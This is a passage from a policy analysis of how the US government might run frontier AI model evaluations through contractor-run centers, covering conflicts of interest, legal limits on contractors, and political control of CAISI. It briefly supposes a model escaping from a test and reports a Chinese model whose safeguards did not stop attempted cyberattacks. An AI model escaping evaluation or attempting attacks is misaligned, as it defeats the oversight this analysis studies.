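Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 scientists would have access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI researchers with security clearances would also review some of the uses and advise on AI safety, so the national laboratories would get safety advice from a company whose models they might test.

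By August 2025, OpenAI's models were running on Venado's classified network, which Los Alamos shares with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. NNSA (2025) added that scientists across the national laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Los Alamos had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing its models' reasoning. That work is useful experience for a tester, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to protect its relationship with OpenAI.

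Livermore has had similar ties to Anthropic. In July 2025, Anthropic announced that it was making Claude available to all of the laboratory's roughly 10,000 staff. It later agreed to a multi-year partnership with the Energy Department under the Genesis Mission, offering researchers a team of its engineers to build AI agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. Anthropic said the work could affect all 17 national laboratories. Google DeepMind has also offered all 17 access to its AI tools for science.

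Nvidia's ties to Los Alamos mostly involve equipment. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor chips, and according to NNSA (2026), Los Alamos is designing its next two supercomputers with Nvidia and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Nvidia and Los Alamos have also agreed to work with Oklo, a nuclear reactor developer, on plutonium fuel and on nuclear power for AI data centers at the laboratory. Nvidia is less likely than OpenAI to submit a frontier model for testing, but it sells chips to the leading developers and has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI and Anthropic.

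In most of these arrangements the laboratory is a customer or research partner, which creates a weaker conflict of interest than receiving a fee for each test. Scientists who use several companies' models also have less reason to favor any one of them. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has softened a test result to please a developer.

Still, a laboratory can lose access to a company's products when the government acts against that company. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley among the places where staff were using Claude and might have to unwind their projects. It's unclear whether Livermore still uses it. If a test at Livermore led to a similar order, the testers' colleagues could lose a tool they relied on.

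A center could also be biased against a company. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk that month, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Defense contractors operate all four centers in Liu's plan. A government test might not count as commercial activity, but Anthropic could reasonably doubt that the test would be fair.

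Liu doesn't propose using the weapons laboratories, so their ties are only indirect evidence against the claim. But the four defense centers and their operators have ties of their own:

- The Software Engineering Institute wrote a 2024 paper with OpenAI staff on how to evaluate language models for cybersecurity tasks.
- Anthropic pledged $2 million in 2025 for energy research and cybersecurity education at Carnegie Mellon, which runs the institute.
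- OpenAI included MIT, which runs Lincoln Laboratory, in a 2025 program of research grants and computing support for universities.
- MITRE announced in 2024 that it would spend $20 million on an Nvidia supercomputer for federal agencies' AI work.

MITRE's ties to AI companies may grow through its work for the Commerce Department. In August 2026 NIST joined the Genesis Mission and assigned its part of the work to the two AI centers that MITRE runs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia are all partners in the mission, though they may not work with MITRE's centers.

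The gifts to Carnegie Mellon and MIT are tiny compared with the universities' budgets and probably have no effect on testers in a separate unit. The joint paper is more relevant because it is about the kind of test Liu wants the institute to run. Working with OpenAI may have improved the institute's methods. It could also have given OpenAI an early idea of how the institute would test its models, which rivals might resent.

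Liu is right that the centers' income doesn't depend on whether a model passes. But the centers have an interest in staying on good terms with the developers, so it is wrong to say they have no stake.

### CAISI and the Scale AI agreement

CAISI also needs good relations with developers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government. Neither fact shows that CAISI's results are biased, but a developer that dislikes a result could offer its next model later, or with its safeguards fully on. An FFRDC without legal powers would face the same risk.

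In other respects CAISI has fewer conflicts of interest. Congress funds it, and the federal law on employees' financial conflicts covers its staff. Its parent agency takes part in the Genesis Mission, but that is a more distant tie than having thousands of colleagues who use a developer's model every day.

Private testers can have closer ties to AI companies. Hatheway notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with, though she praises METR for its evaluations and for publishing them. An FFRDC could avoid this problem by paying the normal price for computing and model access from its federal budget.

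In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorized to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* pointed out that Scale's main business was providing AI training data. Scale would therefore be testing models made by its customers and potential customers.

Scale AI said that its research arm and the institute would develop the tests together, in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Testing would be voluntary, and developers could use the results to improve their models and decide whether to share the results with the government.

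This arrangement had two weaknesses. Scale could help write a test and then sell developers data that would raise their scores on it. Developers could also withhold bad results, which would tend to make models look better than they were. Suppose ten developers took a test, four did badly, and three of those four withheld their results. The government would see seven results, one of them bad, and might think that 14% of the models had a problem when the true share was 40%.

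Scale could reply that it had expertise, including from testing models for the Defense Department, and that the government would otherwise have to build costly testing facilities. Tests developed with a government institute are also better than tests a company designs alone. But in June 2025, four months after Scale's selection, Meta bought 49% of the company for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. Meta develops its own frontier models, so the government's outside evaluator was now almost half owned by a company it might evaluate. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave.

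An FFRDC would be safer on this point. Its sponsor could forbid it from selling data or testing services to developers, and nobody can buy a stake in MITRE or a university. The FAR's conflict rules would also apply to its contract. They might not have applied to Scale, because a research agreement under which no one buys anything is generally not a government contract.

### A conflict at the Institute for Defense Analyses

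FFRDCs have had conflicts of interest despite their duty to avoid them. In 2006 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs one of the four centers in Liu's plan, studied whether the Air Force should buy F-22 fighters under a multiyear contract. It estimated that the contract would save about $225 million. The institute's president, the retired admiral Dennis Blair, was also a director of EDO, which made parts for the F-22.

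The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, drew attention to the connection. Blair left EDO's board and later resigned from the institute. The Defense Department's inspector general found that he had broken the institute's conflict-of-interest rules by not recusing himself, but had not influenced the study.

The institute had suitable rules, but an outside group had to get them enforced. The group could connect the study's conclusion to Blair's seat on the board because both were public. If an AI center kept its results and its staff's outside interests secret, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a similar conflict.

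### What could reduce bias?

| Remedy | Where it would help most | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Keeping one company's secrets from staff who work with a rival | Doesn't remove the organization's own interest in the result |
| Divestment | Staff or managers who own shares in a developer | A laboratory can't easily give up the chips and models it uses |
| Recusal | People who have worked with a particular developer | Few people can run the most specialized tests |
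| Cooling-off period | Staff who move between the center and a developer | Makes recruitment harder |
| Published methods | Showing that every company faces the same test | Some tests must stay secret |
| Second tester | Checking a doubtful result | Costs more, and needs more access |

Firewalls may include separate offices, restricted computer accounts and separate pay systems. The FAR Council cautions that a barrier to information may not be enough when the conflict involves an affiliate. For instance, if a laboratory's director wants to renew a partnership with OpenAI, restricting access to the testers' files won't stop the director from pressuring the testers. It would help more to have the head of testing report directly to the sponsor and to keep the laboratory's partnership staff out of decisions about the testers' pay and promotion.

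Recusing whole laboratories would be impractical for tests of nuclear risk. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia all share Venado and its OpenAI models, so the government could not send an OpenAI model to a weapons laboratory with no ties to the company. It could recuse individual scientists instead. Anyone who had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, for example, could explain how it works but should not decide whether it passes.

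Cooling-off periods need more care, because a center would want to recruit from developers and let people return to them. A two-year ban on joining any AI company would put off many good candidates. A more reasonable policy would bar new staff from testing a former employer's models for a year or two, and bar departing staff, for a shorter period, from working on products that compete with the models they tested. Current rules require restrictions on a contractor's future work to end on a set date or after a specific event, and the same principle would make sense for employees.

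Much of the risk would disappear if the center decided what counted as a failure before it saw the model. The FAR Council recommends writing contracts that leave less room for subjective judgment, but a good tester sometimes has to investigate something nobody expected. The center could publish its standard tests and thresholds where secrecy allowed, and report any further judgments separately with its reasons. It should also publish its ties to developers, including joint projects and discounts. That would cost very little and go well beyond the FAR's requirement to inform the sponsor.

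A second tester would provide the strongest check, but repeating every evaluation would roughly double the cost. Repeating one in five, chosen at random, would add about $4 million to $10 million a year to Liu's plan. If the center softened five reports in a year, the second tester would have about a 67% chance of examining at least one. The center could not know in advance which evaluations would be repeated, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

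The second tester should have different ties from the first. Livermore would be a poor check on a Los Alamos test of an OpenAI model, since both labs use OpenAI's models on the same machine. UK AISI might be better for unclassified tests, if the administration and the developer allowed it. For classified tests, CAISI could send cleared staff to watch the work and repeat part of it.

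## What may a contractor-run center decide?

A contractor-run center may test a frontier model and advise officials on what the results mean, but government employees must decide what to do about them. Federal rules bar all contractors, including FFRDCs, from performing "inherently governmental functions", tasks so tied to the public interest that only government employees may do them. The ban doesn't cover most evaluation work. But an official who can't judge a technical report may approve whatever the center recommends, so the government needs its own AI experts even if a contractor runs every test.

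### The legal line

In the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, Congress defined a function as inherently governmental if its connection to the public interest requires government employees to perform it. That definition is nearly circular. In a policy letter to agencies, the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011) kept it and added two tests. A contractor may not perform a function that meets either test.

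One test is whether the work by its nature exercises the government's sovereign power, as arresting someone does, however little judgment it takes. The other concerns discretion. A contractor may not commit the government to one course of action over another unless existing policy limits the acceptable choices and officials meaningfully oversee the decision.

Contractors may still recommend actions, emphasize some conclusions over others, choose their techniques and decide how often to test.

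The FAR's *7.503 Policy* also contains the ban, and its examples include determining agency policy and approving federal licensing actions and inspections. When an agency sends a contracting officer a description of the work it wants, an official must confirm in writing that none of it is inherently governmental. The *FAR Overhaul* text keeps the ban. The FAR Council has also proposed a formal rewrite of this part, according to the Federal Register (2026), but the rewrite can't change the FAIR Act's definition of an inherently governmental function.

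### Work that needs closer supervision

Contractors may do some tasks that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy calls "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Its examples include helping to develop regulations, providing inspection services, and working where a contractor might see confidential business information. The last example would cover most tests of unreleased models, even routine ones.

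A civilian agency must give special consideration to using its own employees for such work. If it uses a contractor, it must:

- set out in the contract the range of decisions the contractor may make
- arrange for officials to review those decisions and, where necessary, approve them
- assign enough qualified employees to supervise the work
- identify the contractor's reports as such if outsiders might mistake them for the government's
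- deal with conflicts of interest

The office allows FFRDCs to do closely associated work under these conditions. But it says that neither the centers nor their employees may perform inherently governmental functions, despite the centers' special relationship with their sponsors.

### From test design to punishment

The office advises agencies to classify each activity separately, because a single program can include several kinds of work. Neither its advice nor the FAR mentions AI testing, so the classifications below are an interpretation.

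| Step | Likely class | What the center could do |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a test | Closely associated, if officials will base policy on it | Write the tasks and scoring rules for officials to approve |
| Running the test | Closely associated, if it involves a developer's secrets | Do all of it |
| Interpreting results | Closely associated | Explain the results and recommend a conclusion |
| Setting a danger threshold | Inherently governmental | Propose several thresholds and estimate the effects of each |
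| Designating a model | Inherently governmental | Report how the model compares with the threshold |
| Delaying release | Inherently governmental | Advise on the danger and how long a fix might take |
| Ordering a fix | Inherently governmental | Suggest fixes and check whether they work |
| Punishing refusal | Inherently governmental | Supply technical evidence |

Government employees don't automatically have the power to take the last three steps either. Testing under the White House order of June 2026 is voluntary, so officials could delay a release only under some other legal authority, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic.

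### Where lawyers could disagree

The hardest line to draw is probably between designing a test and setting a threshold. Suppose an official decides that a model is dangerous if it completes half of a set of hacking tasks. If the center chose the tasks, it also determined how dangerous a model has to be to complete half of them. A developer's lawyer could argue that the center had made government policy. The government could reply that the official saw the tasks and could have rejected them, but that reply would hold only if the official understood them.

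Recommended fixes could raise a similar dispute under the Gottheimer-Lawler bill, which would generally require developers to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If an FFRDC wrote those recommendations and the NSA forwarded them unchanged, the center would in practice be giving developers orders. The procurement office warns against contractor work "so close to a final agency product" that it preempts the official's decision.

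Lawyers could also argue about which rules apply to the Defense Department. The department's supplement to the FAR, the DFARS, allows it to contract out closely associated "acquisition functions" only if it can't reasonably make its own personnel available. Testing a developer's model doesn't look like an acquisition function, since the department isn't buying anything from the developer. But if the restriction applied, officials would have to explain why the NSA's cyber experts couldn't do the work.

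These disputes might never reach a court. The policy letter gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, even a court ruling that a function is inherently governmental on constitutional grounds would not necessarily stop the government from contracting it out. Enforcing the limits therefore depends heavily on the agencies themselves.

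### "Exceeds", "undetermined" or "does not exceed"

Liu's plan for the defense centers is legal, at least as written, because an FFRDC would only report how a model compares with the threshold, and the NSA's director would decide whether to designate the model.

Choosing among the center's three possible results takes more judgment than it appears to. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate and the model succeeds in 62 of 200 runs, or 31%. If the runs are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 25% to 37%. The center could report "exceeds", because 31% is more than 30%, or "undetermined", because the model's true rate could easily be below 30%.

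The choice depends on whether it is worse to miss a dangerous model or to raise a false alarm. That is a value judgment, and the FAIR Act definition reserves value judgments in government decisions for federal employees. The NSA should therefore write the rule before the test. For example, a result could count as "exceeds" only if the whole interval is above 30%, and as "does not exceed" only if the whole interval is below 30%. With 200 runs, 74 or more successes would count as "exceeds", 48 or fewer as "does not exceed", and 49 to 73 as undetermined.

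More runs would narrow the undetermined range, but they would not settle how hard the testers should try. A model might succeed more often with better software tools or a larger budget for each attempt. Contractors may choose their techniques, so the center's staff could choose the tools and budget, but that choice might determine the result. The contract should at least specify a minimum effort and require the center to report what happened when it tried harder.

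The NSA would also have to decide in advance how to handle an undetermined model. It could treat the model as covered, order more tests or let the developer proceed. Treating it as covered seems reasonable while the framework is voluntary, because the main burden on a cooperating developer would be up to 30 days of government access. That default would be much harder to justify if the law made designation a ground for blocking a release.

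The director must also be free to disagree with the center. For instance, a high score might be poor evidence of a model's real abilities if the model had seen the test tasks during training. A good center should usually be right, so frequent agreement wouldn't prove that the director was merely signing reports. It would be more worrying if the NSA's staff never asked for the logs or a second run.

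The number of reports could make careful review hard. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency wants access to far more than a few selected models. Like Liu, Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticizes combining a secret benchmark with the director's final say.

### How close is the comparison with FedRAMP?

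In the Federation of American Scientists memo, Liu describes the plan as "mirroring" FedRAMP. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors report on a cloud service's security but can't authorize an agency to use it. An agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

FedRAMP has since introduced a faster process called 20x. In November 2026, Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first company to complete the full version at "Class C", roughly the old "moderate" level, according to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026). Certification is still separate from an agency's own authorization to operate the service.

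FedRAMP is good evidence that the government can repeatedly separate technical assessment from official decisions. Cloud companies usually pay their FedRAMP assessors, and Liu's plan would improve on this by having the government pay the FFRDC.

But the official's job is easier under FedRAMP. Its security requirements are public, and an assessor can often check whether a company meets a requirement such as encrypting stored data. There is no comparable list for deciding whether an AI model is too good at hacking, so the official has to judge the test as well as the result.

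The consequences also differ. An agency that accepts a cloud service's risk mostly risks its own data and operations, and another agency can refuse the same service. The NSA's director would make one designation for each model, and a mistake could affect people who never chose to use the model. A cloud company that fails its assessment can fix the problem and apply again, while an AI developer may have only days before a release.

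### Would the official just sign the report?

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a regulator can keep its formal authority without understanding what it approves. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorized Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on its behalf. Boeing added software called MCAS to the MAX that could automatically push the plane's nose down, and made the software considerably more powerful during development. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

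An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was not involved enough to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate. It recommended that the FAA review whether its office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced engineers.

The comparison has limits because Boeing was checking its own product and had a strong financial interest in approval, while an FFRDC would be testing someone else's product. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even better engineers can't review a change nobody tells them about, so the government's experts would need full access to the center's logs and the right to question its staff.

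Supporters of an FFRDC can also point out that the same problem exists inside government. A commerce secretary or NSA director will rarely understand an AI evaluation in detail, whoever runs it. The official has to rely on someone, and a good FFRDC may be more reliable than a small, overworked government team.

Government employment is not enough to make a decision sound. But officials can direct government employees and reassign them at will, while they have to work with a contractor's staff through a contract. They also need someone who can tell them when the contractor is wrong, and that person should not work for the center, which has an interest in renewing its contract.

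### How many experts would the government need?

The FAR has a general requirement that a sponsor be able to evaluate its center's work, and the procurement office adds some detail. For as long as the contract lasts, an agency must have enough trained employees to make independent judgments, approve or reject the contractor's work and perform all the inherently governmental functions itself. Federal rules don't set a number of employees, but the agency should consider how complex and risky the work is and how strong its existing staff are.

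The agency must also be able to continue any task critical to its mission if the contractor fails, using its own staff, another contractor or both. CAISI would therefore need copies of the test software and people who could run at least the most important tests.

As a rough illustration, suppose two government experts spent three weeks reviewing each report. Liu's 15 to 30 evaluations a year would then take 90 to 180 weeks of work, or two to four full-time employees. Four would cost about $1.7 million to $1.8 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rates. But the reviewers would need to understand subjects as different as hacking and biology, and someone would still have to set thresholds and negotiate with developers. A team of 10 to 20 seems more realistic for a broad program.

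Time could be a bigger problem than staffing. If the center needed 28 of the June order's 30 days to test a model, two reviewers would have two days to spend on the report, not three weeks. The procurement office warns that the government may have to do the work itself if time pressure keeps officials from exercising real control.

Government experts could reduce the delay by following the tests as they happen and reviewing early results. But they couldn't direct the center's staff day to day, as they would government employees, because that could turn the arrangement into an unauthorized "personal services" contract. The agency should agree on checkpoints with the center in advance, such as approval of the test plan and a review halfway through.

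CAISI is the obvious place for these experts if Commerce sponsors the center. The Federation of American Scientists also chooses CAISI in its proposal for NAIL, but doesn't estimate the number of reviewers needed. A center could hire CAISI's best people at salaries CAISI can't match, which would make the FAR's expertise requirement harder to meet. For Liu's defense centers, the NSA would need most of the expertise, though CAISI could help review unclassified work.

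An FFRDC could therefore take over much of CAISI's testing, but Commerce would still need CAISI or a similar office to judge the results and make the decisions. Even if the center had hundreds of researchers, closing CAISI would leave Commerce without the expertise it needs to sponsor it.

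## Who would control the center?

The sponsoring agency would control an FFRDC's mission, funding and renewal, but usually not its choice of director or its daily work. An agency head can change an in-government institute much faster, as the Trump administration did with CAISI in 2026. An FFRDC would probably have escaped some of those changes, but its sponsor could still have cut its funding, and it would not have had more influence than CAISI over the government's decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

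### What an agency head can do

| Lever | In-government institute | FFRDC | National laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Agency head picks the director and can remove them | Operator picks the director; the contract may require the sponsor's approval | Operator picks the director, with the Energy Department's approval |
| Priorities | Agency head can change them by memo | Sponsor sets them through the agreement and task orders | Department sets them through yearly plans and program funding |
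| Budget | Agency head requests money and can shift some of it | Sponsor can order less work | Department can order less work |
| Publication | Agency head can block it | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract and a security review |
| Urgent tasks | Staff can switch the same day | Quick if an existing order covers the task | Quick if the department has already approved and funded the work |
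| Closure | Agency head can reorganize it, unless Congress objects | Sponsor can end the contract or let it expire | Department can replace the operator more easily than it can close the site |

The sponsoring agreement removes few of these powers. The FAR doesn't require it to say who chooses the director or who may publish, so the sponsor and operator have to settle both in the contract. The agreement does protect the center's mission. Commerce couldn't turn an AI testing center into an export promotion office without the same justification it would need to found a new center. But the agreement doesn't oblige Commerce to order any tests, and a standard clause in federal contracts lets the government end the contract early for its own convenience.

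The center's main protection is that its staff work for the operator rather than the Commerce Department. A commerce secretary who disliked a researcher's findings couldn't fire or reassign that researcher, and would have to raise the matter with the operator.

CAISI has neither protection. The U.S. Department of Commerce set out the center's tasks in an announcement that also kept it within NIST, and the department can change those tasks with another announcement.

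The agency head's freedom to reassign staff can also be useful. If a developer reported that its model had escaped from a test, Commerce could assign CAISI's whole staff to the problem the same day. An FFRDC could respond as quickly only if its sponsor had already written a broad enough order.

### CAISI's directors

Reports differ on how Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job in April 2026. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days into his tenure. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead. A department official thanked Burns and said Commerce had decided to go in a different direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials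 asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

The accounts differ on who decided to drop Burns and whether he had properly started. In all of them, the administration dropped someone it had just chosen, and none gives his performance as the reason.

An FFRDC might have kept Burns. He would have worked for the university or nonprofit that operated the center, and the White House would have had to persuade it to let him go. That would have been slower and more awkward, but the White House could have applied a lot of pressure because the operator would have wanted its contract renewed. An operator with large defense contracts might also have avoided hiring a former Anthropic employee, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk two months earlier.

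Fall's departure is weaker evidence of political interference. He resigned in July after three months, and a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, 2026). A letter from the top Democrat on the House committee on competition with China cites reports that the White House ousted both men (Khanna, 2026), but Axios's account doesn't support this for Fall.

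The long vacancy afterwards is easier to blame on the administration. Commerce expected to name a new director within weeks of Fall's resignation, but in November the head of NIST was still filling in. An FFRDC's operator could have searched for a director without waiting for the department. But contractors can also have trouble keeping directors, as the Software Engineering Institute did when it lost two in its first year.

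### The halt to publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out that month's executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The Journal linked the directive to growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a reasonable ground for withholding some details, but not for withholding every report.

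The halt was only partial. CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. In July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. No comparable report on an American model seems to have appeared since June.

CAISI also left some results out of its reports on Chinese models. Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship, although the administration had told it in the AI Action Plan to study both and publish its evaluations where appropriate.

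Members of both parties objected to the halt. In a June 30 letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

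An FFRDC might not have been free to publish either. In 2005 RAND's Arroyo Center, the Army's FFRDC for studies and analysis, finished a study that criticized the planning for the occupation of Iraq. RAND prepared an unclassified version for the public, but the Army blocked its publication. The Army later said the analysts had taken a broader view than it wanted. RAND released the study in 2008, after the New York Times reported the story.

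The Iraq study shows that a sponsor can hold back an FFRDC's work for years without declaring it secret. A better contract might have prevented this. For example, Commerce could agree that an AI center may publish any unclassified report 30 days after sending it to the department, unless the department objects in writing for one of a few listed reasons, such as protecting a developer's trade secrets. The operator would then have a contractual right to publish, but it might still hesitate to use that right against the wishes of the agency that pays for its work.

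The contract would protect the center more reliably in smaller matters. In May, Commerce removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* predicted that both critics and supporters of US policy would see the removal as evidence of disagreement inside the government. An FFRDC would have had its own website, so Commerce would at least have had to ask it to take the page down.

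### Who decided about Anthropic and OpenAI?

Senior political officials made the decisions on both companies' models, and CAISI seems to have had little influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the June letter imposing export controls on Anthropic. Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Cairncross clashed with Bessent over the response and thought the Treasury had become too involved. Meanwhile, Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

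Transformer gives a similar account and adds that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. It also says CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but gives few details of that decision.

Other evidence supports this. Hatheway noted in May, before the executive order, that industry sources were calling CAISI "sidelined". In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software flaws across federal agencies. The White House named Commerce as a participant but not CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. In October, President Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. WKNO's *Trump names national intelligence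 chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists members from the intelligence agencies, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal personnel office and the Pentagon, but none from Commerce.

An FFRDC would probably have had even less influence on these decisions. If Commerce had sponsored it, its report would have gone to the same secretary who had access to CAISI's advice and seems to have used little of it.

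A formal place in the process, like the one Liu's plan would give a center's reports, would help more than a different employer.

### The move toward the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made.

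Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to do the work.

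Both could happen, since an official who works near the president's advisers is easier to consult and easier to pressure. The new reporting line may not last. *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Clayton was to take over Cairncross's old office temporarily in late November, while the nominee for the post awaited Senate confirmation. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence and the president's AI czar, so he may have little time to supervise a testing office.

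The White House couldn't have moved an FFRDC's leaders in this way, because they would work for the operator. It could have borrowed a few of them temporarily under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but only if they and the operator agreed. The Commerce officials who read the FFRDC's reports would not have this protection, so the White House could have moved them instead.

### MITRE's cuts in 2025

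FFRDC operators are vulnerable to cuts because their sponsors don't have to buy a fixed amount of work. In April 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 employees in Virginia, after the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had canceled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts. MITRE had probably lost other work too, because $28 million would pay for fewer than 150 people for a year at roughly $190,000 each, the rate implied by recent orders for NIST's cybersecurity center. It's unclear how much of the lost work belonged to MITRE's FFRDCs.

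Another case that month certainly involved an FFRDC. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program through one of its Homeland Security centers. The program gives each publicly known software flaw an identifying number, which security teams around the world use to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. On April 15 MITRE warned that the program's funding would run out the next day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract for 11 months at the last minute.

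Neither case shows that officials were punishing MITRE for its findings. But an administration that wanted to punish a center could use the same methods. It could order fewer tests without dismissing anyone or explaining itself in much detail. CAISI, by contrast, kept its $10 million appropriation through the trouble of 2026. Its staff are civil servants, who generally have more protection against dismissal than a contractor's employees.

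A center with several customers would be harder to punish. In 2019 the Pentagon decided to end the MITRE-managed contract for JASON, a group of academic scientists who had advised the government since 1960. JASON survived because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as its sponsor. An AI center that also worked for the Energy Department and the NSA might survive a dispute with the Commerce Department in the same way, though a president who disliked its work could tell all three agencies to stop using it.

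### The British institute

UK AISI, which has links to the prime minister's office and the security agencies, is the best evidence for keeping testers close to ministers. The closeness began with the institute's predecessor, a taskforce whose chair, Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. An outside contractor would struggle to get the same access. The institute kept its role when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024.

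Ministers can also change what the institute studies. When the government renamed it in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The government said the same about bias, and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The institute now does a lot of well-regarded work on the subjects ministers chose.

The British arrangement might not work as well in Washington. British ministers normally can't hire or dismiss individual civil servants, who stay in their jobs when the government changes. An American president fills thousands of posts with political appointees, and the White House could evidently remove CAISI's director within days. Transformer also questions whether the US could simply copy the British model, partly because the two governments work so differently. Moving CAISI closer to the White House would give it the closeness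 that benefits the UK institute, but without the civil service protections that limit the main danger in Britain.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain also has an outside body for AI research, the Alan Turing Institute, and ministers changed its course without running it. Several universities and a government research council founded the charity in 2015, and it has its own trustees and chief executive. In 2024 it received a government grant of £100 million over five years, about the maximum length of an FFRDC's sponsoring agreement.

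In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chair, calling for defense and national security to become its core work and for changes in its leadership. He also said the government might review the institute's long-term funding the following year. The institute agreed to do more on defense, and its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September.

Kyle's letter was one of several causes. The institute was already weak, and a weak institution is easier to pressure, whatever its legal form. It had begun to close projects and cut jobs, and staff had protested about its leadership. In August some of them complained to the charity regulator that the institute was in danger of collapse. Critics inside and outside government had also questioned whether it had achieved enough in AI.

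Still, the case shows that a multi-year grant and a separate board can do little to protect an organization that depends on one funder. The same could easily happen to an FFRDC. The main difference from CAISI was speed. Innes left about two months after the minister's letter, while Burns lasted four days. The extra time gave staff, trustees and the press a chance to argue about the changes, a modest form of independence that CAISI's staff didn't have.

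### Micromanagement at the Energy Department

A sponsor can also take over decisions that an FFRDC is supposed to make for itself. Three think tanks accused the Energy Department of doing this in 2013. A commission that Congress created to review the national laboratories reached a similar conclusion in 2015, finding that trust between the department and many of the laboratories had broken down. It recommended that the department give the laboratories more freedom over how they did their research and hold them responsible for the results.

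The department can also redirect a laboratory openly. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory, which a contractor runs, laid off 114 people in May 2025, and that December the department renamed it the National Laboratory of the Rockies. An administration that cared less about AI safety could do much the same to a testing program at a laboratory.

Officials might respond to an embarrassing test by demanding to approve every later test the AI center runs. If the sponsor had to approve each prompt set, cloud purchase and draft report, the center would be slower than CAISI and no more independent. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NAIL and CAISI exchange staff often, which could give officials enough confidence in the center's work to leave it alone. But it would also bring the center closer to the officials it was supposed to be independent of.

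### Would a statute protect CAISI?

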